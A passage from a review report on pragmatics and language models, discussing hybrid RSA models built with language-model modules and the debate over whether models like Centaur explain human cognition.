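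Qiu and colleagues take a position between two extremes. One is that people learn all of pragmatics the way they learn the rest of a language, so predicting text is enough. The other is that people work out every intended meaning on the spot from literal meanings. The plain models do well, which they take to suggest that a great deal can be learned. They also take their results to suggest that explicit reasoning about a listener still helps in many cases, since adding RSA improved the clues. This seems a fair reading for comprehension, where plain prediction already did well. For production, the improvement came from explicit steps that researchers added outside the network.

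## The case for using language models as parts of explicit cognitive models

*On the Same Wavelength?* found that an explicit RSA step helped a language model choose better clues in the Wavelength game, and that the step worked better when it could choose among 32 candidate clues instead of ten. Some researchers want hybrids like this to serve as theories of human pragmatics as well as better clue-givers. In such a theory, the language model would supply the alternatives that people consider and the world knowledge needed to judge them.

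In their 2026 paper, Tsvilodub and colleagues describe three ways to get this material. Researchers can write it themselves, but then the model covers only a few examples, and they may choose alternatives that make its predictions correct. They can collect it from people in extra experiments, which is expensive. Or they can ask a language model, much as they would ask a panel of participants.

The third option is appealing because it doesn't require understanding how the language model works inside. Every cognitive model leaves some steps unexplained. RSA, for example, takes a listener's prior expectations as given and explains only how the listener uses them, so a language model could supply those expectations.

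### Proposers, evaluators and selectors

The paper's framework, SAGE (ScAffolded Generative models for Explanation), divides a pragmatic task among three kinds of module. Proposers are language models that generate alternatives, such as other things a speaker could have said. Evaluators, usually also language models, judge these alternatives, for instance by checking whether a sentence is true or how typical a situation is. Selectors are ordinary rules that combine the results to produce an answer. In the blue-square game, a proposer would generate the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", an evaluator would determine which words are true of each object, and the RSA equations would be the selectors.

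This division lets researchers test a cognitive model piece by piece. They can remove a step to see what it contributed (an ablation) or ask people to check what a single module produces. Tsvilodub and colleagues did both in three case studies, mostly using GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. They argue that a weaker language model may even be more informative about what the explicit steps can and cannot do.

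### Describing one scene among several

The first case study is a reference game played with written descriptions of simple scenes, such as a large blue pill in front of a blue wall. The speaker must describe one scene so that a listener can tell it apart from the others. The program adapts Dale and Reiter's (1995) Incremental Algorithm. A proposer writes four or eight sentences about the scene, each mentioning one detail. An evaluator checks every sentence against every scene, and a rule calculates the share of other scenes that each sentence excludes. If a sentence excludes them all, the program outputs it. Otherwise the proposer adds another detail to the most distinctive sentences, for up to five rounds.

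Tsvilodub and colleagues ran 100 games each with one, four and eight other scenes, and one of them scored the results by hand. With four or eight other scenes, the program's descriptions were more distinctive than those GPT-3.5 gave when prompted once, with a worked example, to do the whole task. With one other scene, there was no clear difference. A reduced version of the program, which picked the best of ten sentences after one round, did worse than both the full program and the single prompt.

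These results measure only success on the task, since the study did not compare the descriptions with human ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the Incremental Algorithm because it needs exactly one proposer and one evaluator, and they do not consider it a strong candidate for how people choose descriptions.

The evaluator was the weak part. In games with four other scenes, the program often had a sentence after one round that already singled out the right scene, but it kept adding details. That can only happen if the evaluator wrongly judged the sentence true of another scene or false of the right one. In a separate check on about 50 test items, the evaluator was right 82% of the time. The final descriptions were still good, because an unnecessary detail rarely makes a description less distinctive.

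### Unusual wording for unusual events

"Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, perhaps a shooting. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct. Linguists call the second inference a manner implicature, because it comes from unusually long or odd wording. Basic RSA has trouble with it because, if both sentences have the same literal meaning, nothing in the model links the longer one to the unusual event.

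SAGE's second case study uses an older idea, that a simpler expression blocks a more complicated one from having the ordinary meaning. The program receives the speaker's sentence and descriptions of a typical and an atypical event. For each event, a proposer writes three natural ways to describe it. If an evaluator judges any of these simpler than the speaker's sentence, the program rules out that event. Another evaluator ranks the two events by typicality, and the program picks the most typical event that it hasn't ruled out. In the sheriff's case, a proposer might suggest "Black Bart shot the sheriff" for the typical event. This is simpler than "caused the sheriff to die", so only the atypical event is left.

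Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this on 15 short stories. When they asked GPT-3.5 directly which event the speaker meant, it nearly always chose the typical one, so it was right for almost every plain sentence and wrong for almost every odd one. The program was right about 80% of the time for both, so it did worse on the easier plain sentences and much better on the harder odd ones.

The 80% leaves out runs in which the program ruled out both events, so its success rate over all runs was lower. The correct answers also came from linguistic theory, not from people's choices on the same stories. Thirty-four participants rated the naturalness of the proposer's sentences from 0 to 100. They found them as natural as the sentence that theory pairs with each event, and about 24 points more natural than the other sentence. This supports the proposer as a source of ordinary wording. But the program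 depends on the sentences' complexity, which participants did not rate. They also rated the plain sentence as more natural than the odd one for atypical events, which does not fit well with a theory that reserves odd wording for those events.

### Grice's maxims as a program

The third case study turns Grice's verbal account into an algorithm. In one of its stories, Betsy goes to a talent show where her friend Alex performs, and someone later asks her how it went. If she answers "Alex sang a song", she gives so little information that the listener can infer the performance was probably dull. If she answers "Danny's performance was excellent", the listener can infer from the irrelevant reply that she probably doesn't want to talk about Alex.

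The program works through Betsy's answer in four steps:

1. An evaluator takes nine assumptions drawn from Grice's maxims, such as that the answer is relevant, and decides for each whether the answer gives reason to doubt it.
2. Another evaluator chooses the most plausible violation. For an utterance $u$ and a violation $a$, it calculates $\log \frac{P(a \mid u)}{P(a)}$ from a language model's probabilities. This measures how much more likely the description of the violation becomes after the utterance.
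3. A proposer receives the violation and suggests four things that Betsy could be trying to convey.
4. An evaluator matches each suggestion to one of four answer options, and the program gives the option with the most matches.

The options are the target, a literal competitor and two distractors. Tsvilodub and colleagues used 24 new stories with five versions each, and 20 stories from an earlier study by Jennifer Hu and others. They also tested 285 people on the new stories. They ran the program with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the results with those from asking each model directly.

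Three ablations tested whether the maxims mattered. One replaced them with more intuitive wording. Another used nonsense containing the same key words, such as the assumption that Betsy's answer is "relevant to building a house". The last dropped the assumptions and went straight to suggesting interpretations. The table shows the odds of choosing the target relative to asking the same model directly, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. A value of 1 means no change.

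| Assumptions in the program | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Intuitive wording | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Nonsense | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Averaged over the three models, Grice's maxims give the best result. But most of the gain remains when the maxims are replaced with nonsense assumptions or removed, so it must come mainly from suggesting several interpretations and taking a vote. With GPT-4o, the program had no advantage. The Gricean program also predicted the spread of people's choices over target, competitor and distractors far better than GPT-3.5 alone, and somewhat better than Llama alone. With GPT-4o, the program and the plain model fitted people's choices equally well.

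Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave the first evaluator's task to about 90 people, who judged whether Betsy-style answers violated particular assumptions and most often saw no violation. GPT-3.5 reported violations in almost all answers, even those the researchers had written to be plain and literal. People's judgements did not differ clearly between the kinds of answer either. Listeners may therefore understand Betsy without noticing which maxim she has broken. If so, the algorithm's first step is part of the problem, whichever model carries it out.

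### Good suggestions, uneven judgements

From these studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that language models make better proposers than evaluators. The proposers worked reasonably well with simple prompts, and small changes in wording mattered little. The evaluators were much more sensitive to wording, and their quality depended on the kind of judgement. They correctly identified the more typical of two events in 92.5% of 62 samples. Judging literal truth was harder, and recognising violated maxims was harder still.

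They suggest that language models do well on judgements that people find easy to make and put into words, and badly on more theoretical ones. This seems plausible, since people often write about what is typical and seldom about which maxim a remark violates. Designers of hybrids could therefore rephrase a theoretical question as an intuitive one wherever the theory allows it. They could also compare the probabilities of strings instead of prompting for a verdict, or train small models specifically to judge literal truth.

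The evidence for the proposers is weaker than it looks. In the Gricean study, 108 people rated the model's suggested interpretations about as highly as the researchers' own target interpretations. But in most conditions, people did not clearly prefer the target over the literal competitor either, so the ratings could hardly have distinguished good suggestions from poor ones. The suggestions scored 11 points higher than the literal competitors on average, according to the paper's appendix (the main text reports the same figure in the opposite direction). Nearly all of that difference came from literal answers, where the gap was 59 points. When the speaker said too much, the suggestions scored 12 points below the literal competitor. 83% of participants also failed the attention check, although the results looked similar without them.

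### The question behind the question

A customer asks for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and the barista says, "No, but we have iced coffee." A plain "no" would have answered the question, and a full list would have been more informative. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) started from an existing RSA-style model of such answers and replaced its hand-written parts, one after another, with language models. This let them compare each hybrid with the fully explicit model and with people.

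The explicit model begins with a simple respondent who only says yes or no. A questioner with a goal $D$, such as getting a cold soft drink, asks the question $q$ whose expected answer would help most. The barista then works back from the question to the goal:

$$P(D \mid q) \propto Q(q \mid D)\, P(D)$$

Here $Q(q \mid D)$ is the probability that someone with the goal $D$ would ask $q$. Finally, the barista chooses a response $r$:

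$$R_1(r \mid q) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D \mid q}\big[(1-\beta)\, I(r) + \beta\, V(D, r) - C(r)\big]\Big)$$

$\mathbb{E}_{D \mid q}$ is an average over the customer's possible goals. $I(r)$ measures how informative the response is, $V(D,r)$ measures how well the customer can then choose something useful, and $C(r)$ is the response's cost. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between being informative and being useful. If $\beta = 0$ and responses have no cost, the barista aims only to tell the customer as much as possible.

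The term $V$ captures relevance, which the basic RSA model lacks. In an exploratory test of whether people think this way, 50 participants explained why a reply like the barista's was reasonable. They mentioned the customer's goals or wishes in 43% of explanations, features that served those goals in 20%, and mere similarity between the items in 21%. Explaining someone else's answer is different from producing one, so this is mild support, as Tsvilodub and colleagues also say.

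Their test had 30 stories of this kind, and people had typed their own answers. Of these answers, 52% offered only the best substitute, 20% offered nothing, 18% offered a similar but less suitable item, 10% listed everything, and none offered only the unrelated item. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini for the neural parts and measured how far each model's predictions were from these proportions.

| What the language model supplied | Result |
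|---|---|
| Judgements of whether answers are true, with or without ratings of how useful each item is | Too many answers offering the unrelated item |
| Usefulness ratings, and truth judgements for yes-or-no answers only | Too many answers listing everything |
| Goals, questions, answers, ratings and truth judgements, combined by the explicit rules | Among the two best fits |
| The same, and also the probability of a question given a goal | Among the two best fits |
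| The whole task, in one prompt with a worked example | Worse fit than versions with more explicit steps |

Most hybrids came close to the fully explicit model, although those with fewer neural parts generally fitted slightly worse. This is encouraging because the explicit model relied on lists written for these stories and on usefulness ratings from 453 people.

The approach worked best for usefulness ratings. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the language model the same question they had asked people, which was how happy someone who wanted one item would be with another. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.92. The question is intuitive and doesn't mention a conversation, so the language model supplies knowledge about drinks while the equations model the pragmatic reasoning. Truth judgements were again a problem, because the module handled plain yes-or-no answers reliably but made more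 mistakes on longer answers that also named an item.

The proposers had limits here too. The ten suggested answers often didn't include offering everything or offering nothing, so the researchers added those two by hand. When 35 people listed goals the customer might have, they often thought of social ones, such as getting the drink for a friend, while the language model mostly suggested variations on wanting the item itself. Its suggestions were plausible but less varied than people's.

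The results also depended on the language model. With the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, the hybrids that used it only for ratings or yes-or-no judgements did about as well as before. Adding proposers made the fit worse, partly because the model often broke the required output format, and the fully neural-and-explicit version produced no usable results. Still, most Qwen hybrids came closer to people than a uniform guess over the five kinds of answer. Qwen alone, asked without an example, was much further from people, at a distance of 0.28 against 0.154 for the uniform guess.

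### Irony and exaggeration

Standard RSA cannot explain irony. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the literal listener gives "terrible" a probability of zero, because the sentence is false of terrible weather. A speaker who wants to inform that listener would never use the sentence for terrible weather, so the pragmatic listener also gives "terrible" a probability of zero. Earlier extensions added the speaker's feelings. A speaker may want to convey annoyance more than facts, and the listener works out both. But the modeller must list the relevant feelings for every setting.

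Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, replace the feelings with a rhetorical strategy $r$, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. Each strategy has its own function $f_r(s,u)$, between 0 and 1, for how well an utterance fits a state under that strategy. It takes the place of the truth value $T(u,s)$:

$$L_0(s \mid u, r) \propto f_r(s,u)\, P(s)$$

For irony, "The weather is amazing" fits terrible weather with a value of 1 and amazing weather with a value of 0. The speaker and the pragmatic listener then work as usual for each strategy, and the final listener averages over strategies according to how likely each one is:

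$$L_1(s \mid u) = \sum_r L_1(s \mid u, r)\, P(r \mid u)$$

They first tested this without a language model, using two sets of human interpretations from earlier experiments. One set was of statements about prices, such as "The kettle costs 10,000 dollars", and the other was of comments on pictures of the weather. The table shows the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities and people's, so lower is better.

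| Model | Prices | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model with feelings, pragmatic listener | 0.0436 | 0.1278 |
| (RSA)², literal listener | 0.0438 | 0.1647 |
| (RSA)², pragmatic listener | 0.0467 | 0.1229 |

The new model is about as close to people as the earlier one, which is a fair result for a model that needs no list of feelings. But for prices, adding reasoning about the speaker made the fit slightly worse than using the literal listener alone. For weather, the researchers trained the strategy function on human interpretations and took the probability of irony from people's ratings, so the small advantage there shows that the structure can represent human judgements but is weaker evidence that it can predict them.

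They then added language models and moved to everyday stories, such as one in which a teacher calls a weak student "really sharp". Mistral-7B supplied the probabilities, and Llama-3.1-8B the alternative utterances. The score was now the probability given to the correct reading, with no comparison to the spread of human answers. On 25 ironic stories, Mistral alone gave the ironic reading a probability of 0.48, while all the (RSA)² listeners gave it more than 0.8. On 25 stories in which the same kinds of remark were sincere, Mistral alone gave the correct reading 0.95, and the best (RSA)² version only 0.77. The program found irony too often because the language model estimated a 45% chance of irony for sincere remarks.

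An ablation showed that reasoning about the speaker had helped very little. The pragmatic listener's prior was Mistral's estimate of what the character probably means given only the story. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues made that prior uniform, the average probability of the correct reading fell from 0.80 to 0.44 in one version and from 0.84 to 0.51 in another. These results are well below the literal listeners' values of 0.74 and 0.85, so the RSA step by itself made the correct reading less probable.

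They trace this to the alternatives. Given the teacher's situation, Llama suggested remarks like "Her scores were well below average", which plainly express the intended meaning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a first-stage listener who hears "This one is really sharp" gives "not clever" a probability of 0.8 and "smart" 0.2, while nine plain alternatives each give "not clever" 0.98 and "smart" 0.02. A speaker who means "not clever" has nine better options, so they pick the ironic remark with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 9 × 0.98), or about 8%. A speaker who means "smart" has no good alternative, so they pick it with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 9 × 0.02), or about 53%. With a uniform prior, the pragmatic listener then gives "not clever" only about 14%, so adding sensible alternatives has turned a mostly correct interpretation into a wrong one.

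A proposer can therefore write natural sentences and still supply the wrong set of alternatives. RSA needs alternatives for every meaning the speaker might have had, and Llama had covered mainly one. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest generating alternatives for each meaning separately. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, draw a related distinction between alternatives that express the same message in other words and those that are merely plausible continuations. They used language models to generate both kinds of alternative to what people had said in recorded conversations. They then modelled the speaker as preferring alternatives with lower cost, and compared several definitions of cost, including length and surprisal. Low surprisal among alternatives with the same message best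 predicted what people had said.

This supports generating alternatives with a fixed message in mind. It is less clear whether it explains how speakers choose what to say. Utting and colleagues interpret low surprisal as low effort, on the grounds that common phrases are well practised. But a network trained on human text should give high probability, and so low surprisal, to what people tend to say, so the same result would follow if it had only learned their habits.

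### What the explicit steps explain

Tsvilodub and colleagues defend hybrid models against the objection that an opaque network cannot be part of an explanation. They argue that the explicit steps explain how people get from one intermediate result to the next, and that the language models only stand in for steps that the theory doesn't analyse, which can be explained in more detail later. This defence is reasonable, and it would apply equally to an RSA model that takes its priors from a survey.

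The defence works only if the unanalysed steps don't already contain the inference that the theory is meant to explain. The usefulness ratings in the café model pass this test, since knowing that iced coffee is a good substitute for iced tea is not a pragmatic inference. The Gricean program fails it because the proposer's prompt gives Betsy's answer and asks what she could be trying to convey, which is the whole problem of implicature. That would explain why the program works nearly as well when the maxims are nonsense. The irony study has a milder version of the same problem, because its baseline uses Mistral's ordinary interpretation as the literal listener. Mistral already gives ironic readings a probability of 0.48, which a literal listener would not do.

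Better performance doesn't show that the steps are right either. Breaking a task into parts gives a language model several attempts and more computation, which may help whatever the parts are. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise this possibility for the café model. The advantage over a plain model also disappeared with GPT-4o, and models have improved greatly since then. If today's models choose the expected answer unaided, the case for a hybrid depends on whether it predicts how people's answers vary and where people make mistakes.

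In several of these studies, a hybrid also got good results despite a faulty part, because another part of the program made up for the mistakes. The scene-describing program succeeded although its evaluator missed correct descriptions, because the loop continued. In the Gricean program, the evaluator flagged violations nearly everywhere, but this did little damage because a later step picked only one. In the café model, unreliable truth judgements caused too many irrelevant answers when the researchers supplied the list of answers, but fewer when the language model had written the list.

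So a good overall fit doesn't confirm each step of the theory, and a poor one doesn't refute it. The Qwen hybrids' poor fit, for example, may be due more to output formatting than to a wrong account of how baristas think. Researchers can check each module separately, as with the usefulness ratings, and replace modules with human data where possible. If the fit barely changes when human ratings replace the language model's ratings, the language model is adequate for that step, and comparing different sets of explicit steps becomes informative. The café model comes closest to this standard so far. Its explicit version used human ratings, people's own explanations give its steps some support, and its predictions are compared with a full distribution of human answers.

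## The case that predicting human answers does not make a cognitive model

In a hybrid model, explicit steps do the explaining and the language model supplies material for them. Sceptics argue that a language model cannot do the explaining by itself, however closely its answers match people's. Their argument has three premises:

1. Very different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so matching people's answers does not reveal how people reach them.
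2. Language models learn from different material and in a different way, so there is little reason to assume that they reach their answers as people do.
3. A language model can learn to fit almost any regular behaviour, human or not, so its fit to human behaviour does not explain why people behave as they do.

If all three are right, a language model that predicts people well is a good proxy for them and nothing more.

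### Same answers, different mechanisms

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, draw on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. A network and a person can give the same answers to a problem while using different representations, algorithms or search strategies. Overlooking this leads to what Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the ascription fallacy, in which someone sees a machine give human-like answers and then explains the machine with the theory that explains the humans.

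An explicit theory can also predict people's answers without describing how they reach them. Frank and Goodman found that people's bets in a reference game closely matched the RSA model's predictions, but this does not show that anyone computes the RSA equations. RSA's advantage is that it specifies steps, such as considering what else the speaker could have said, that experimenters can test separately. With a language model, researchers would first have to find the steps.

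The premise about learning rests on large, well-known differences between children and language models. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while standard language models train on thousands of times more text (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026, *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*). Shah and colleagues add that children learn by interacting with people who help them, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token in a fixed body of text. This difference could matter especially for pragmatics, since a child who misunderstands a remark often finds out at once. But learners with different histories can use the same procedure, so this premise makes a shared mechanism less likely without ruling it out.

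### Centaur

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, is the main test case for the sceptical argument. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each participant's responses in psychological experiments from the instructions and that person's earlier responses. The training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, transcribed into text. Most come from learning and decision-making tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The data did not yet include psycholinguistic experiments, so Centaur tests the general argument but provides little direct evidence about pragmatics.

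They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They measured the average surprisal of people's responses, so lower is better. A value of 0.44 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
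| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Centaur predicted human answers better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model existed. Fine-tuning also improved predictions for logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. These impressive results are hard to attribute to luck because the experiments varied. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

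Centaur also reproduced some of the variety in people's strategies. In the two-step task, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant chooses between two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. Suppose the chosen ship goes to the other ship's planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who simply repeats successful choices will take the same ship again. Someone who considers where each ship usually flies will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. People use either strategy or a mixture, and so did Centaur when Binz and colleagues let it play by itself.

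### Fitting any behaviour

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They compare it with cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, programs that specify how memory, learning and decision-making work and apply the same mechanisms to many tasks. None of these architectures allows memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed, or lists to become easier to remember as they get longer, so the architectures would be wrong if people behaved like that. Centaur could have learned to predict either pattern from suitable data, so we learn less from its success about why people behave otherwise.

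Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour, using a study in which people guessed the choices of either another person or an artificial agent with similar statistics. Like the participants, Centaur was good at guessing human choices (64% correct) and bad at guessing the agent's (35%). This doesn't answer the objection to the method, because a network fine-tuned on the agent's choices would presumably have predicted those.

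Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has 70 billion parameters for 10 million choices, but this objection is weaker. Binz and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained about 105 million additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. That is still about ten per choice, but the tests on new participants and new experiments show that Centaur did more than memorise its data.

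Explicit theories can also be too flexible. RSA predicts that people never choose an object the speaker's word doesn't describe, so researchers usually add a small probability of guessing at random. Franke and colleagues note that the model can then, in principle, match any set of choices in which the target is at least as popular as the competitor, and the competitor at least as popular as the distractor. The parameter $\alpha$ adjusts the ratio of target to competitor choices, and the guessing rate accounts for choices of the distractor. A good fit to one kind of trial is therefore evidence for little more than that order. Franke and colleagues reduce the problem by giving implausible parameter values a low prior probability.

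The title *Not Even Wrong* refers to what would happen if Centaur failed. If its predictions had been no better than chance, the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of its parameters could be responsible, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. By contrast, if listeners in a reference game ignored what else the speaker could have said, that would be evidence against RSA's account of the pragmatic listener. This seems to be the strongest objection, because it applies however accurate the language model is.

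### Evidence beyond people's choices

One way to answer the argument about mechanisms is to look for similarities other than the choices themselves. Binz and colleagues tried this with response times. By a long-established rule called Hick's law, people take longer to decide when the choice is more uncertain. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 58% of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 38% for the cognitive models. (These figures include differences between participants and experiments that the statistical model estimated separately.)

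Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this is not independent evidence. A network trained to match people's choices will be uncertain where those choices vary, which is also where Hick's law predicts slow responses. Any predictor that matched people's choices as accurately would therefore predict response times equally well, whatever its internal process. Orr and colleagues make the related point that, in the few experiments whose transcripts include response times, Centaur predicts a number such as "753.0ms" just as it predicts any other text.

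Binz and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity with brain scans. Centaur's activity predicted the scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. For people reading sentences, which is closer to pragmatics, fine-tuning increased the correlation by only 0.007. Orr and colleagues suspect that such results mainly show that brains and networks both encode what the task is. The method also fits a separate statistical model for every participant and brain region, so a correlation doesn't show which part of the network corresponds to what in the brain.

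Centaur did not receive the same material as the participants, because it read text descriptions of experiments, many of which had used pictures and real-time responses. Orr and colleagues ask what would happen if people had to work from the text version, which in one experiment would mean reading about 135,000 printed trials before the test. Franke and colleagues' reference game avoids part of this problem because people and language models read the same descriptions of the objects.

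### A challenge to Centaur's scores

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that standard language models can score about as well as Centaur. They let five such models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, consult a document about the reward scheme of the two-step task. None had been fine-tuned on human choices. The average surprisal of people's choices was between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with the 0.51 that Binz and colleagues reported for Centaur, 0.61 for the cognitive model and 0.63 for the original Llama.

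The comparison is rough. Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities, but Da Pelo and colleagues could not get probabilities for all their models, so they asked for each of 300 choices 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They also set the temperature to zero, at which a model should always give its top answer. The variation they counted may therefore come from quirks in how companies run the models, not from the models' probabilities. When they withheld the reward information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, so much of the fit must have come from the information they supplied. The study makes Centaur's advantage on this one task look smaller, but it doesn't cover the other 159 experiments.

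They also scored Centaur on how closely its design matches theories of human learning. They listed four requirements for doing the two-step task as people do: updating one's estimates after each reward, using knowledge of the flight paths, keeping information in mind between the steps, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with keeping information in mind, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance.

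Those scores depend heavily on the assumptions. The list assumes one account of human learning, and Da Pelo and colleagues judged Centaur by its general design, without inspecting its activity during the task. A network with fixed parameters can still respond to rewards described earlier in the text, perhaps by keeping something like a running estimate. Finding out whether it does would require experiments on the network itself.

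### Centaur as an aid to theory

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody knows how to get a psychological theory out of a language model, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025). Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur had not faced difficult tests, and that it can behave implausibly because it lacks the limits of human cognition.

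Binz and colleagues had already given a partial answer in a case study in the original paper. It used an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated positively or negatively. They prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. The output was a rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted the choices better than the three theories in the study that first reported the experiment, but not nearly as well as Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

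Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sigma\,(w_{\text{reliable}} \cdot x) + (1-\sigma)\,(w_{\text{equal}} \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ lists the four ratings as 1 or 0, $w_{\text{reliable}}$ is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) and $w_{\text{equal}}$ is (1, 1, 1, 1). The parameter $\sigma$ sets how much reliability matters. If only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B, A scores 1 and B scores $2 - 1.25\sigma$, so people should tend to prefer A when $\sigma$ is above 0.8. The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can read it.

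In this case, the formula explains people's behaviour, and Centaur shows how much of that behaviour is predictable and where a theory fails to predict it. Centaur is therefore valuable as a proxy, but that doesn't make it a cognitive model. Researchers could use the same method in pragmatics by looking for sentences where a language model predicts people's inferences and RSA doesn't. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so the disagreement is partly about how large that step is.

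### What should change for young children

Franke and colleagues add their own reason to doubt that language models explain human behaviour, which they call transferability. Suppose researchers have two models of how adults play a reference game and want to predict how very young children will play it. A model they can adapt only by retraining it on children's answers is less transferable than one they can adjust in advance because they understand how children differ from adults.

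RSA allows this kind of adjustment because it includes a list of the words the speaker could have used, and children may consider fewer of them. In the earlier example with "some" and "all", the RSA listener who heard "some" gave "not all" a probability of 3/4. A child who doesn't think of "all" will imagine a speaker who says "some" in either case, so the probability drops to 1/2. Mentioning "all" to the child beforehand should restore the inference.

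In the blue-square game, the prediction is more surprising. A listener who hears "blue" and doesn't think of the word "circle" should favour the blue circle, with probability 2/3, because the imagined speaker has no other word for the circle but could have called the blue square either "blue" or "square". Experimenters could test this without first fitting anything to children's data.

A language model predicts particular strings of text and has no list of alternatives that researchers could shorten. They could prompt it to answer as a four-year-old would, and Franke and colleagues leave open whether such prompting counts as transfer. But the prompt gives no reason to expect one answer over another, so researchers would have to compare the model's answers with those of real children.

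Two things weaken the argument. First, RSA doesn't supply the assumption about which words children overlook, so someone has to add it. Second, RSA's parameters may not transfer well. In Franke and colleagues' own experiment, the best value of $\alpha$ was about 3.1 for people choosing words and 0.7 for people interpreting them. Language models can also transfer better in practice. When Binz and colleagues moved from two slot machines to three, the cognitive model, with parameters from the two-machine task, did much worse than Centaur, though Centaur had the advantage of training that included tasks with more than three options. An explicit theory makes it clear what should change in a new situation, but its prediction may still be wrong.

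### Showing what is possible

Suzuki and Sugawara defend the scientific value of language models while accepting much of the sceptics' case. They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of science between explaining how something actually happens and explaining how it could happen. Their main example of the second is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a grid and each counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid becomes segregated even when the threshold for staying put is only about a third. The model doesn't resemble any real city, but it undermines the belief that segregation can arise only from strong prejudice.

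Language models could weaken claims of necessity in the same way. Many linguists have argued that children could not learn complex grammar from the speech they hear without strong innate constraints. A network that learned complex grammar without such constraints would count against this claim, even if it worked nothing like a child. Suzuki and Sugawara report that the findings so far are mixed.

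They do not discuss pragmatics, but the argument extends to it. Someone might claim that listeners can infer "not all" from "some" only by considering what else the speaker could have said. A network that drew the inference without doing so would be a counterexample. But to treat it as one, researchers would have to know that the network has no internal equivalent of that reasoning. They can't learn that from its answers alone, so the argument from mechanism applies again.

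A possible explanation must also be credible as an account of people. A network trained on trillions of words shows only what can be learned from that much text. The BabyLM Challenge addresses this problem by having competitors train models on 100 million words or fewer. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, some entries performed about as well as Llama 2 on measures of grammar and language understanding, but many of the best were trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

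To explain how people actually use language, a model would have to meet two further conditions, which Suzuki and Sugawara adapt from neuroscience. It must take in the same kind of input as people and predict a broad range of their behaviour, and its internal workings must correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction. They think some object-recognition networks meet both conditions. These networks' early, middle and late layers match successive stages of visual processing in primates. Neuroscientists don't know the stages of language processing well enough to say what a match would look like. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models are closer to explaining how people could possibly use language than how they actually do.

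### When a fit becomes informative

In their 2025 review, Frank and Goodman are more optimistic about using AI models as cognitive models, but careful experiments are one of their conditions. Frank also co-wrote Shah and colleagues' paper, which describes the four stages of a careful comparison. This report adds the examples from pragmatics.

1. Adapt the task so that the model and people do equivalent things. A text version of the blue-square game must keep the competitor and the distractor, for instance.
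2. Choose a linking hypothesis, such as that the probability of a word corresponds to the share of people who choose it.
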